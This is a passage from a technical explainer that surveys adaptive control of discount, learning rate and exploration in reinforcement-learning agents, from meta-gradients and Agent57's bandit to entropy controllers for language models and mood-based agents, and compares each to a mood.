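The adapted setting, by contrast, moves every time the agent updates its networks, with no separate, slower process that responds only to trends. In practice γ drifts slowly, but only because each step is tiny. Xu and colleagues adjusted γ through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and their optimiser moves the function's input by roughly 0.001 per update. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995, which doubles the horizon from 100 steps to 200, would take around 700 updates even if they all moved γ in the same direction. Each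 update uses 640 steps of play, so the change would take about 450,000 steps.

The algorithm can in principle keep a running trace of how past values of γ have affected the agent's parameters, much like Sutton's h. In the Atari experiments, however, Xu and colleagues set the memory of this trace to zero, so each meta-gradient reflects only how the current γ affected the latest update. If a shorter horizon would slow the agent's progress now but help it after ten thousand updates, the meta-gradient would not reflect the later benefit. This is true even when γ gives the agent a horizon of hundreds of steps in the game.

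### Tuning many settings at once

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to nearly every number in IMPALA's training objective. Besides γ and λ, the agent tuned the weights on the objective's three main parts, which improve the policy, correct the value function and encourage exploration. These weights act somewhat like separate learning rates. The agent also tuned a number that controls how it corrects for learning from play by a slightly older version of its policy. The overall learning rate still fell to zero on a schedule.

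The full version of the agent had two extra sets of outputs, each with its own policy, value function and settings. It trained these only to improve the internal representation they shared with the main outputs. The agent tuned 18 settings in total. After 200 million frames, its median score on the 57 games was 364%, compared with 243% for IMPALA. The extra outputs account for some of the gain, because they also helped when their settings were fixed. But scores rose consistently as Zahavy and colleagues let the agent tune more settings. In a suite of simulated movement tasks, a version without the extra outputs raised the average score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000.

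In the comparison with mood, the setting closest to patience is the discount that governed the agent's own behaviour, and it converged to 0.995, the same value as in the fixed standard. The discounts of the extra outputs fell lower and kept changing, but those outputs never chose an action. Zahavy and colleagues pointed out that the settings clearly adapted and the agents performed better, but that neither fact shows that the adaptation caused the improvement.

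They also revisited whether the networks need γ as an input. In their own code, adapting γ without the input lowered the median only from 243% to 240%. Adapting γ and λ with the input gave a median of 281%, but the full agent did better without the input. The sharp fall to 183% in the 2018 experiments may therefore have depended on details of that system, and agents don't always need information about their own settings.

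### Learning the target itself

Discounting is only one way to turn a sequence of rewards into a learning target. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the discounted return with the output of a neural network. Their algorithm, FRODO, feeds the network a stretch of rewards, value estimates and action probabilities, and the network outputs a target for the agent's value estimate. After the agent makes five updates with these targets, FRODO evaluates the agent with a conventional objective and adjusts the network by meta-gradient, all within a single run.

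In one small test, an agent wandered left and right along a chain of five states. Leaving on the right always earned 1, while the reward for leaving on the left switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. FRODO was not given a rule such as Sutton's, but it learned an update that recovered from each switch with much smaller errors than a standard method did at any tested value of λ.

On the 57 Atari games, FRODO started slowly because it had to discover how to learn while it was learning to play. It eventually outperformed IMPALA by a clear margin. Training ran for 16 billion frames, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments. FRODO also needed a penalty to keep successive targets roughly consistent with each other, since performance was worse and less stable without it.

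In eight games examined closely, the learned targets varied throughout training and differed from game to game. They stayed close to the conventional target only in Pong. This is better evidence of real change over an agent's lifetime than the discount that settled at 0.995, but the change is harder to describe as a mood. The network still receives a discount as an input, but that number no longer determines how much the agent values future rewards. That now depends on thousands of connection weights, none of which alone corresponds to patience or impatience.

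### Errors in the meta-gradient

All these methods assume that the gradient they calculate points in the right direction, at least on average. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) showed that it is often wrong even on average, for two reasons.

The first is that an agent learns from a limited sample of experience, so each update is noisy, and the noise does not cancel out when the algorithm scores the result. Suppose noise makes an update land on 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the score is the square of the result. The average update is 1, which scores 1, but the average score is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Meta-gradients have the same mismatch. Larger samples reduce it slowly, because the bound Liu and colleagues derived only halves when the sample size quadruples.

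The second problem arises when the algorithm differentiates through more than one update. The first update changes the policy, which changes the experience that the second update would learn from. Tracing the effect of γ through both requires second derivatives, which standard automatic differentiation software miscalculates because it treats the experience as fixed. The 2018 method avoids this error, which Liu and colleagues describe as a coincidence, because it differentiates through only one update, but FRODO is affected because it differentiates through five.

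In tests on eight Atari games, a version of the 2018 method that looked three updates ahead did worse than the same agent with no tuning. Correcting the second derivatives improved it substantially. A controller that looks only one update ahead avoids the second error but ignores the long-term effects of a setting, while one that looks further ahead may move in the wrong direction unless corrected.

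A meta-gradient also works only on settings that affect the update smoothly. Zahavy and colleagues tried to tune one that doesn't, the cut-off in IMPALA's correction for outdated play, and the median score fell to 301%. The Atari agent Agent57 chooses its settings by trying them instead of using derivatives.

### Update rules learned over many lifetimes

Most of the latest methods learn the whole update rule in advance, across many agents. The best-known example is DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), its released rule, Disco103, matches or beats hand-designed objectives on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter games. That paper compares Disco103 with a hand-designed algorithm in cooperative tasks, where partners learn at the same time and each one's updates change the situation the other faces.

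*GREMLIN* (2026) follows DiscoRL on a smaller scale. Thirty-two agents learn in parallel with the same rule, and a new agent replaces each one at the end of its limited lifetime. Meta-gradients from all the agents improve the rule. *GREMLIN*'s agents lived for 100,000 to a million steps, and the whole process took about 225 million steps. DiscoRL's agents lived for 20 million to 200 million steps, and an earlier version of its rule, learned on the 57 Atari games, needed about 34 billion steps in total.

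A second line of work searches for update rules without a meta-gradient. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models write and revise update rules as code, and an evolutionary search selects among them. The agent's network and optimiser stay the same, so the candidates differ only in their update rules.

The *GREMLIN* team froze each finished rule before testing it on new agents. A frozen rule is more like an inherited temperament than a mood, because it reflects what happened to earlier agents, not to the present one. It can still respond to the present agent's experience, however. DiscoRL's rule includes a recurrent memory, which carries information forward from earlier in the agent's learning. If an agent using this rule has a slow, general state that depends on its own history, that state is probably in this memory,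 and no designer has labelled it as a discount or a learning rate.

### Learning rates that trade performance against effort

None of these methods treats learning itself as costly. An animal that learns quickly may pay for it in energy and attention, and Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, worked out in January 2026 how fast it should learn if so. Their learner earns its current performance, P, at every moment and pays a cost of c α², where α is its learning rate and c sets how expensive effort is. It has a fixed amount of time and wants the largest total. The best learning rate turns out to be

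α = √( (P_final − P_now) / c )

where P_final is the performance that the learner will have reached by the end.

On the best schedule, current performance plus current cost, P + c α², stays constant. At the end, no time is left to benefit from further learning, so α is zero and the constant equals P_final. The cost at any earlier moment is therefore P_final − P_now, and solving for α gives the formula.

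If a learner will end up at 0.9, is now at 0.5, and has a cost of c = 0.1, its best learning rate is √(0.4/0.1) = 2. (Learning here is continuous, so rates above 1 are possible.) The rate should fall to 1 by the time performance reaches 0.8 and approach zero as performance nears 0.9, so the learner should work hardest early on. If progress stalls for a while, the formula keeps the rate the same rather than raising it.

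The learner has to estimate P_final, and Njaradi and colleagues suggest that it could do so by recalling similar things it has learned before. If an underconfident learner whose performance is 0.5 expects to reach only 0.6, its learning rate is 1 instead of 2, and if it never revises that expectation, it will stop at 0.6. An overconfident learner puts in too much effort. In simulations with neural networks, the schedule still beat the best constant learning rate when the estimate of final performance was wrong by up to 20%.

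This is the most psychological of the rules so far, since the learner's view of its own prospects sets how much effort it puts into learning everything else in the task. Pessimism makes it disengage, which is reminiscent of low mood. But mastering the task also lowers the learning rate. A learner that has given up at 0.6 and one that has succeeded at 0.9 both have α = 0, so we have to look at the learner's expectations to tell despair from satisfaction.

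The formula is also narrower in scope than Sutton's rule, because it assumes a single, unchanging task, smooth progress, a known end, and no discounting of later rewards. Sutton's rule keeps the learning rate high while the world keeps changing, but this formula always lowers it to zero. The learning rates of Cinotti and colleagues' rats rose instead, but the best lever kept changing, so that result is weak evidence against a theory of unchanging tasks.

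## How does Agent57 choose how much to explore and how far ahead to look?

Agent57, which DeepMind built in 2020 to play Atari games, chooses from a fixed set of 32 pairs, each combining a weight on novelty with a discount factor. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks a pair and learns to favour the ones that score well, so Agent57 doesn't need a meta-gradient.

### A novelty reward that does not run out

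Agent57 inherited its way of exploring from an agent called Never Give Up. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary novelty bonuses. These shrink as places become familiar, so the agent loses its reason to go back to a place even if it has never explored what lies beyond. Their agent adds a bonus that partly renews itself with every new game:

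r = r_game + w × r_novelty

Here w is the novelty weight. (The papers use β for this weight, but β stood for inverse temperature above.) The novelty reward is the product of a short-term part and a long-term part.

The short-term part is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar states the agent has already met in the current episode (one play of the game from start to finish). The agent clears the memory used for this count when the episode ends.

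The long-term part depends on everything the agent has seen in training. One network, with random weights that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar screens, so the error measures unfamiliarity. The factor is 1 when the error is average or below, and it rises by 1 for each standard deviation above average, up to a maximum of 5.

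Suppose the agent reaches a state that resembles four others from the same episode, and the prediction error is two standard deviations above average. The novelty reward is the short-term factor of 0.5 times the long-term factor of 3, or 1.5. With a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.45 to the game reward. Once such states are thoroughly familiar, the long-term factor drops to 1 and the addition shrinks to 0.15. It stays above zero because the short-term count restarts with each episode.

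The count also has to ignore changes unrelated to the agent's actions. In a busy street, every moment looks new because the pedestrians have moved. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a network to work out which action led from one screen to the next, and compared states using only the network's learned features. They tested this method in mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. The agent learned to follow each corridor as far as it could and then backtrack. With an untrained network, the agent could earn rewards for novelty by stepping back and forth between two squares while the colours changed.

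An agent that always collected this bonus would never fully concentrate on the score. Never Give Up therefore learns a family of policies with novelty weights from 0 to 0.3. One network represents them all and receives the chosen weight as an input. The policy with a weight of 0 plays only for the score, but it benefits from what the network learns through the others. This made Never Give Up the first agent to get a positive score in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. It crossed 14 rooms in that game before it received any reward.

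### Thirty-two pairs on one line

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) kept the family of policies and extended its range of discounts. At one end is a policy with a novelty weight of 0 and a discount of 0.9999, which gives a horizon of about 10,000 steps. At the other end, the weight is 0.3 and the discount is 0.99, for a horizon of about 100 steps. Agent57 makes 15 decisions per second of game time, so the longer horizon is about eleven minutes and the shorter one is about seven seconds. Most of the policies have fairly short horizons, with only seven of the 32 discounts above 0.997, which corresponds to about 22 seconds.

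Agent57 combines curiosity with a short horizon because novelty rewards arrive at almost every step, and an agent can learn to collect them without looking far ahead. Game rewards may be minutes apart, and a discount factor close to 1 brings the policy's objective closer to the actual score.

The controller can only select from pairs of settings that range from exploring heavily with a short horizon to focusing on the score with a long horizon. It can't combine heavy exploration with a long horizon, because no pair has both an exploration weight of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9999. When the two settings change together during training, this is partly because the designers tied them together.

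Policies at opposite ends of the line may want very different things. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrated this with a room containing a single coin, where picking up the coin ends the episode. A policy that plays for the score goes straight to the coin, while one that seeks novelty avoids it and visits every other square. Never Give Up struggled to represent both in one value function once the novelty weight was large. Agent57 uses one network for the value of game rewards and another for the value of novelty, and combines them:

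Q = Q_game + w × Q_novelty

The change helped most in *Surround*, where Never Give Up did no better than random play and the version with separate networks was nearly perfect. *Surround* is much like the coin room because trapping the opponent earns a reward but also sends the player back to the start.

### Where the bandit came from

Never Give Up chose among its policies at random, so each got an equal share of play whether or not it was helping. The Never Give Up paper suggested adapting the novelty weight during training, perhaps by meta-gradient. Agent57 instead uses a bandit, an idea its paper credits to Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*.

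Schaul and colleagues let a bandit choose how an Atari agent behaved in each episode. The bandit could change the temperature, the rate of random actions, the chance of repeating the last action, a bias towards particular actions, and how optimistically the agent used its value estimates. Ideally, it would have favoured the settings that produced the most learning, but learning progress is hard to measure during training, so they used the episode's score instead. They argued that an agent usually has a few exceptionally good episodes before it can play that well reliably.

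On the 57 Atari games, the bandit's median score was 113% of the human level, slightly below the 118% for a fixed setting that researchers had already tuned. It came this close while choosing among 60 combinations, many of which were poor. This is useful because the best fixed setting varied from game to game, and results from the first tenth of training did not reliably predict which setting would end up best.

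Agent57's bandit controls the discount as well as exploration. The agent learns a separate policy for each pair of discount and exploration settings, and the bandit chooses between these policies. Schaul and colleagues' bandit instead adjusted how the agent acted on a single set of value estimates.

### How the controller picks a pair

Agent57 learns from 256 actors, copies of the agent that play separate copies of the same game. Each actor has its own bandit, which works as follows:

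1. At the start of an episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 pairs.
2. The actor follows the policy for that pair until the episode ends.
3. The bandit records the game score for the episode, without discounting and without the novelty reward.
4. The experience goes into a shared store, from which the agent trains its networks.

The bandit judges every pair by the same measure, the undiscounted score, much as Xu and colleagues' meta-gradient used a fixed reference discount. If it used each pair's own return, it could choose a policy just for collecting novelty rewards.

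After trying each pair once, the bandit picks the pair a with the highest value of

mean(a) + b × √(1 / N(a))

Here mean(a) is the pair's average score within a window of recent episodes, and N(a) is how often the bandit picked it in that window. The second term is a bonus for pairs that the bandit has rarely tried, and its weight, b, is 1. The formula is a simplified form of the upper confidence bound, a standard method. The window excludes old scores because they are a poor guide to how well a pair suits an agent that has since improved.

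Each actor's bandit has a window of 160 episodes and half the time picks a pair at random instead of using the formula. A separate copy of the agent, the evaluator, measures performance and contributes no experience to learning. Its bandit has a window of 3,600 episodes and picks at random only 1% of the time. The actors need separate bandits because they take random actions at different rates, from 40% of the time down to about 0.03%, and the best pair for an actor that often acts at random may not be the best for one that rarely does.

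Suppose an exploratory pair has a mean score of 10.0 after 100 tries, and a long-horizon pair has a mean of 9.8 after 4. Their bonuses are √(1/100) = 0.1 and √(1/4) = 0.5. The totals are 10.1 and 10.3, so the bandit picks the long-horizon pair although its mean is lower. If the next episode scores 5, that pair's mean falls to 8.84 and its bonus to 0.45. Its total is now 9.29, so the bandit goes back to the exploratory pair.

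### What happens when everything gets better

Adding 50 to every score in the original example raises the means to 60.0 and 59.8 and the totals to 60.1 and 60.3, so the bandit still picks the long-horizon pair. The controller's ranking of the options doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall, whereas people usually expect a mood to reflect whether life is good overall. Schaul and colleagues made a related point that their own bandit ranks the options the same way whether each option's payoff is its score or its improvement over the current policy, since using the improvement only subtracts the same amount from every score.

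A general change in scores leaves the choice the same only once the window has refilled. Until then, some of the scores in the window are out of date. If every pair's score has just risen by 50 and the exploratory pair is picked at random, it scores 60, which replaces one of its old scores of 10. Its mean rises to 10.5 and its total to 10.6, which beats the long-horizon pair's 10.3 even though both pairs have improved equally. If every score had dropped by 50 instead, the same pick would have scored −40 and lowered the exploratory pair's total to 9.6. A general rise therefore briefly favours whichever pair the actor has just used, and a general fall favours a different one. Neither pushes the agent consistently towards more exploration or a longer horizon. In Khamassi and Tzafestas's controller, by contrast, a fall in reward always increases exploration for a while.

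The result also depends on whether the extra reward is added per episode or per step. Adding 50 points to every episode would not change the ranking, but adding one point to every step would favour pairs that make episodes last longer.

Multiplying the scores does affect the choice, because the bonus doesn't grow with them. If every score were 100 times larger, the totals would be 1,000.1 and 980.5, and the bandit would choose the exploratory pair. In games where scores run into the thousands, the bonus has almost no influence, so the bandit tests other pairs mainly through its random picks.

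An actor keeps the same pair for the whole episode, whatever happens, and an episode can last up to half an hour of game time. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their system and suggested that an agent might do better if it played steadily through familiar territory and more randomly once it reached somewhere new. The 256 actors may also be using many different pairs at once, so Agent57 as a whole has no single setting for how much to explore or how far ahead to look.

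### What the controller achieved

In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 Atari games, with a separate training run for each game. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It took longer on games with very rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. The last game it passed was *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

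*Skiing* is hard because the player gets no reward until the end of the run, when every missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The agent has to connect a gate missed early on with a penalty much later, which requires a discount very close to 1. A fixed discount of 0.9999 works reasonably well in *Skiing*, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that it made learning very unstable across the full set of games. The bandit lets an agent use this discount where it helps and avoid it elsewhere.

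"Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" tested this part of the design on R2D2, the agent on which Never Give Up was based. R2D2 has no novelty reward, so the bandit chose only among discounts. The capped mean below counts any score above the human level as 100%, so very high scores on some games can't make up for low scores on others. The version of R2D2 in the table calculates its learning targets with Retrace, as Agent57 does.

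| Agent | Games above human baseline | Capped mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 52 | 94.2% | 1,458% |
| R2D2 (Retrace) with bandit | 54 | 96.9% | 2,358% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 95.1% | 1,360% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 100% | 1,933% |

Adding the bandit to R2D2 raised the number of games on which it beat the human benchmark from 52 to 54. On a set of ten especially hard games, it raised the capped mean score by nearly 20 percentage points. Adding the bandit to Never Give Up with separate networks produced a smaller gain. Agent57 had a lower median score than R2D2 with the bandit, so the novelty reward helped on the hardest games but hurt performance somewhat on the others.

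In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, the evaluator first chose pairs with a high novelty weight and a short horizon, then moved to pairs with a low novelty weight and a long horizon. In *Skiing*, it settled on a long horizon as soon as the agent began to learn. In *H.E.R.O.*, it generally chose a high novelty weight and a short horizon throughout.

These histories are better evidence of change within an agent's lifetime than Zahavy and colleagues' discount, which converged to a constant, but they don't show that the change improved the scores. As with the meta-gradient results, some of the benefit comes from finding a suitable setting for each game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues hypothesized that varying the settings during training helps further. R2D2 with the bandit also differed from plain R2D2 in learning a family of policies, which may have helped by itself.

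### A successor that learned 200 times faster

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented an agent called MEME that passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, compared with 41 years for Agent57. Averaged over the games, MEME needed 63 times less experience than Agent57.

MEME simplifies the controller by using one central bandit for all the actors. The bandit chooses among 16 pairs of exploration and discount settings, with discounts from 0.97 to 0.9997, or horizons of about 33 to 3,300 steps. It gradually gives old scores less weight instead of discarding them when they leave a sliding window. This brings the controller a little closer to a single, slowly changing state of the whole agent, although the actors can still use different pairs at the same time.

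MEME's speed came mostly from changes outside the bandit. In tests that removed one improvement at a time, performance fell most without the change to how the agent updates its value estimates. Agent57 had calculated its learning targets with an older copy of its network, which is stable but slow. MEME uses the current network and blocks updates that would move an estimate too far from the older copy's. Kapturowski and colleagues reported that the bandit's own settings "did not seem to be very important". They suspected this was because MEME trains all its policies on all the experience, whichever policy collected it, so a poor choice of pair wastes less experience.

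### Holding a language model's entropy steady

Adaptive control of exploration has since become common in training language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training tends to reduce the policy's entropy, sometimes very quickly. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that rewarding an action that was already likely makes the policy more concentrated, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. A capable model's likeliest answers are often correct, so most rewards concentrate its policy further. The model may then become more reliable on a single attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts, because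 its attempts are too similar.

An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient is standard in games and robotics. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that it can fail with language models. In one run, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after 200 steps, and the fixed coefficient could not correct it. The paper proposes adjusting the coefficient to keep entropy within a range.

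*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an especially simple controller with a target entropy of 0.2 per token, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The entropy bonus has a coefficient that starts at 0. After each training step, the coefficient rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount if entropy is above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. If entropy stays at 0.15 for the first three steps, the coefficient climbs to 0.015. If entropy then jumps to 0.25, the bonus switches off and the coefficient falls to 0.010. With this rule, entropy generally stayed at or above 0.2 while a 7-billion-parameter model trained, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily.

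Later controllers change the entropy target or how they reach it. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) bases the target on the model's entropy at the start of the run and gives problems different coefficients based on difficulty. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional-integral control, a standard engineering method that responds to both the current gap from the target and the accumulated past gaps. The accumulated term corrects a small gap that would otherwise persist. The system in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) can switch between raising and lowering entropy, which makes entropy swing by smaller and smaller amounts. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) filters which of the model's answers contribute to each update, so engineers can make entropy follow a planned curve, much like a learning-rate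 schedule.

Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole of training predicted test accuracy better than entropy at the end. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, while differences in the last few steps hardly mattered. Models trained with their entropy controllers could also keep learning when moved to a new task. But a controller is not always the main remedy. Petrenko and colleagues traced some of the entropy loss to common training software that rounds the model's outputs to 16 bits, which limits increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. Fixing the numerical problems was enough to set a record on AppWorld, a test in which models operate simulated apps.

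These systems adjust exploration across everything the model is learning, in response to the model's own state, but they control entropy rather than success. Under the rule in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, a model that answers every problem correctly gets the same coefficient as one that fails them all if their entropies have followed the same path. The rule is even less sensitive to how well the model is doing than Agent57's bandit, which compares scores. The method in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* takes some account of success, because its coefficients depend on how difficult each problem is for the current model.

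### Exploration without an exploration setting

An agent may not need an exploration setting. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three options with unknown chances of giving a reward. Those chances stayed the same for a block of episodes, 30 on average, and then changed. The model learned to estimate the value of each option from a record of recent choices and rewards, and it always picked the option with the highest estimate. It received no novelty reward or entropy bonus, and it took no deliberately random actions.

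It still explored, and across repeated trials its choices varied at the start of a block and became more consistent as evidence built up. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible value for each option and picks the highest.

The behaviour depended on the environment staying the same across episodes and on the model remembering it. When the odds changed after every episode, the score fell to 0.04, since nothing the model learned was useful for long. When the model could see only the last 32 tokens of its history, the score fell to −0.05. Results were similar in a small grid where the model had to reach a goal without falling into holes.

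Rentschler and Roberts had also expected the model to need a long horizon, because exploration gives up reward now for reward later. But when they set the discount between episodes to zero, so that later episodes counted for nothing, the score with the three options barely changed. They suggest that the model's estimates vary in a seemingly random way with the details of its history, which would make it behave as though it were using Thompson sampling. In the grid, where the consequences of an action take longer to appear, removing the long horizon lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

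The process still included some exploration, because Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of completely random choices and gave it some random experience before each test. The tasks were also tiny compared with an Atari game. Even so, the trained model shifted from varied to settled behaviour as the record of experience in its memory changed, much as Agent57 did in *Gravitar*, but it had no exploration setting for a controller to change.

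## What happens when designers build a mood into a learning agent?

The designers of Agent57 and the meta-gradient agents wanted better scores, and any likeness to mood is a by-product. Other researchers started from emotion and built agents with variables they named fear, stress or mood. In 2017, Moerland and colleagues surveyed 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning. Designers can build emotion into a learning agent in many ways, and only some change a control setting.

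The survey lists four sources for an emotional variable. It can come from internal needs, such as a robot's low battery, or from appraisals, which are general judgements about a situation, such as how new it is. The other two sources are rewards and value estimates, and a hard-wired link from a sensor. The variable can then change the reward, add to the agent's description of its state, adjust the learning parameters or influence the choice of action. In some systems it doesn't affect learning and only lets a robot show people its condition.

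Changing an agent's reward is different from changing a setting such as its learning rate. Suppose a robot's well-being is 10 minus the amounts by which its energy and water fall short of their ideal levels. If energy is 3 short and water is 2 short, well-being is 5. Drinking enough water to reach the ideal level raises well-being to 7, and some designers call that increase happiness. If the increase counts as reward, the robot will learn to look for water, but its learning rate, horizon and exploration will stay the same.

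Of the systems that do change settings, two from 2012, by Shi and colleagues and by von Haugwitz and colleagues, include fear but connect it to different parameters. Williams and colleagues (2015) reversed the usual order by having their system learn which signals should affect which parameters before they attached the names of emotions. The signals included the agent's ratio of successes to failures, how much of the state space it had not yet seen, and the accuracy of its world model.

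The names designers give variables are a poor guide to what a system calculates. Moerland and colleagues tabulate how designers define "control", a standard appraisal, and find hardly any overlap. Control is high in one system when successes outnumber failures, in another when the agent has often visited its current state, and in a third when no obstacles are near. It is more useful to ask what changes a variable, what it affects, and whether anyone compared the system with an equally well-tuned controller that has no emotional name.

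### Exploring more when rewards fall

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, built an agent that keeps two running averages of reward, one over about 50 steps and the other over about 375. The difference between them sets a number, e, from 0 to 1, which Broekens calls artificial affect. It is high when the agent is doing better than it is used to. Affect then sets the inverse temperature, β:

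β = β_min + e (β_max − β_min)

If β ranges from 3 to 9, an affect of 0.8 gives a β of 7.8 and an affect of 0.2 gives 4.2. When two actions differ in value by 0.5, the agent picks the better one 98% of the time at the higher affect and 89% of the time at the lower.

The psychological evidence was mixed on whether good moods increase or decrease exploration. One experiment suggested that people in a positive state let go of an old task more easily, which would mean that good moods favour exploration. Another linked less focused attention to neutral affect, which suggests the opposite. Broekens therefore built both versions. Type A explores more when affect is low, and type B explores more when affect is high.

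In the main test, the agent had to find food or water at the end of one arm of a two-armed maze. The reward moved to the other arm every 200 trials without warning. At all four switches, Type A needed the fewest steps to find the reward on the trial when it moved. At the last two, agents with a fixed β needed 1.25 to 2 times as many steps. The fixed agents that explored most came closest to Type A, but they kept wandering and, unlike Type A, never fully settled on the shortest, four-step route. Type A's advantage shrank over time, and by the fourth switch it was mostly confined to the first trial. By then the agents knew both arms and only had to relearn which way to turn.

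A second maze had a small reward of 0.25 near the start and a reward of 1 farther away. Affect-controlled exploration helped the agent find and prefer the larger reward, and let it collect the smaller one in the meantime.

Type B is a useful control because it used the same signal as type A and similar ranges of β, but changed β in the opposite direction. It shows that varying β is not enough by itself. The other comparisons all used fixed values of β, so the experiment doesn't show whether this controller is better than other adaptive ones. Khamassi and Tzafestas's controller is more or less the same as this one, without the name. The maze results are evidence for their shared method of setting exploration, regardless of what the gap between the two averages is called. Both controllers respond to falling rewards rather than low ones, as does the mood that Chelu and Precup (2025) built into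 an agent as momentum.

### Seventy agents in a good mood

In *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues gave each of 70 simulated robots a mood from 0 to 100. The robots wandered around an arena, and when two met they played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always gets more by defecting, although both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

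Three things move an agent's mood after each round:

- The mood rises if the latest payoff beats the agent's average, and falls if the payoff is below it.
- It rises by the amount of the agent's average payoff.
- It falls if the agent's average differs from its opponent's, because the model assumes that people dislike inequality. The lower the mood, the larger this penalty.

The second of these has the odd effect of raising mood when everyone defects. If all agents always defect, every payoff and every average is 1, so there is no inequality and each agent's mood rises by one point per meeting. An agent that starts at 50 will be above 70, which counts as a good mood, after 21 rounds of the worst outcome for the group. Collenette and colleagues acknowledge this effect and rely on it to get cooperation started.

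Mood affects two parts of the learning process, the first of which is memory. The agents use Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, but they replace the usual estimate of future reward with an average of up to 20 remembered payoffs. The lower an agent's mood, the further back the average goes, on the theory that people in bad moods think for longer. An agent with a mood of 25, for example, averages three-quarters of the payoffs it remembers.

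The second is exploration. Agents normally have a 10% chance of taking the action that looks worse. But if an agent in a good mood is about to defect, or one in a bad mood is about to cooperate, the exploration rate goes up. Feehan and Fatima, who retested the model in 2022 in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that the agent then chooses again with an exploration rate of 0.9.

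When the agents could not recognise each other, plain Sarsa ended with mutual cooperation in 1.7% of rounds. Adding the memory, without letting mood affect exploration, raised this to 8.4%. With the strongest effect of mood on exploration, it reached 78.9%.

Most of that rise follows from the exploration rule by simple arithmetic. Suppose that every agent is always in a good mood and has learned to prefer defection. On its first choice it cooperates by accident 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases it chooses again, and with an exploration rate of 0.9 it switches to cooperation in nine cases out of ten. It therefore cooperates in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of rounds, and two such agents both cooperate in 83% of them. The same calculation works for weaker effects, if the strength of the mood effect is simply added to the usual rate of 0.1:

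| Strength of mood effect | Mutual cooperation if all agents prefer to defect | Mutual cooperation in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.137 | 0.144 |
| 0.4 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.499 |
| 0.8 | 0.828 | 0.789 |

The close match suggests that agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma still preferred defection while the rule kept overriding them. At the highest strength, the results could not show a change of preference anyway, because an agent that prefers cooperation would also cooperate 91% of the time. On the rare occasions when such an agent is about to defect, the second choice usually leads it to defect after all.

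Learning seems to matter more in a second game, the Stag Hunt, where cooperating gives the highest reward if the other player also cooperates. At a strength of 0.6, mutual cooperation reached 0.804 in the Stag Hunt, compared with 0.499 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simple calculation also fits less well when agents can recognise their opponents. In that condition, the strongest rule raised mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.211 to 0.632, well short of 0.83.

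In the four conditions in the table, mood works mainly as a switch that turns on above 70. Collenette and colleagues also ran a version in which the strength of the effect depends on how good or bad the mood is. In this fairer test of a graded mood, mutual cooperation among agents that could not recognise each other was 0.366. Plain Sarsa and the memory-only agents are sensible baselines, but the study lacks the crucial baseline of agents with no mood that always reconsider before defecting. Judging by the arithmetic, those agents would probably do about as well.

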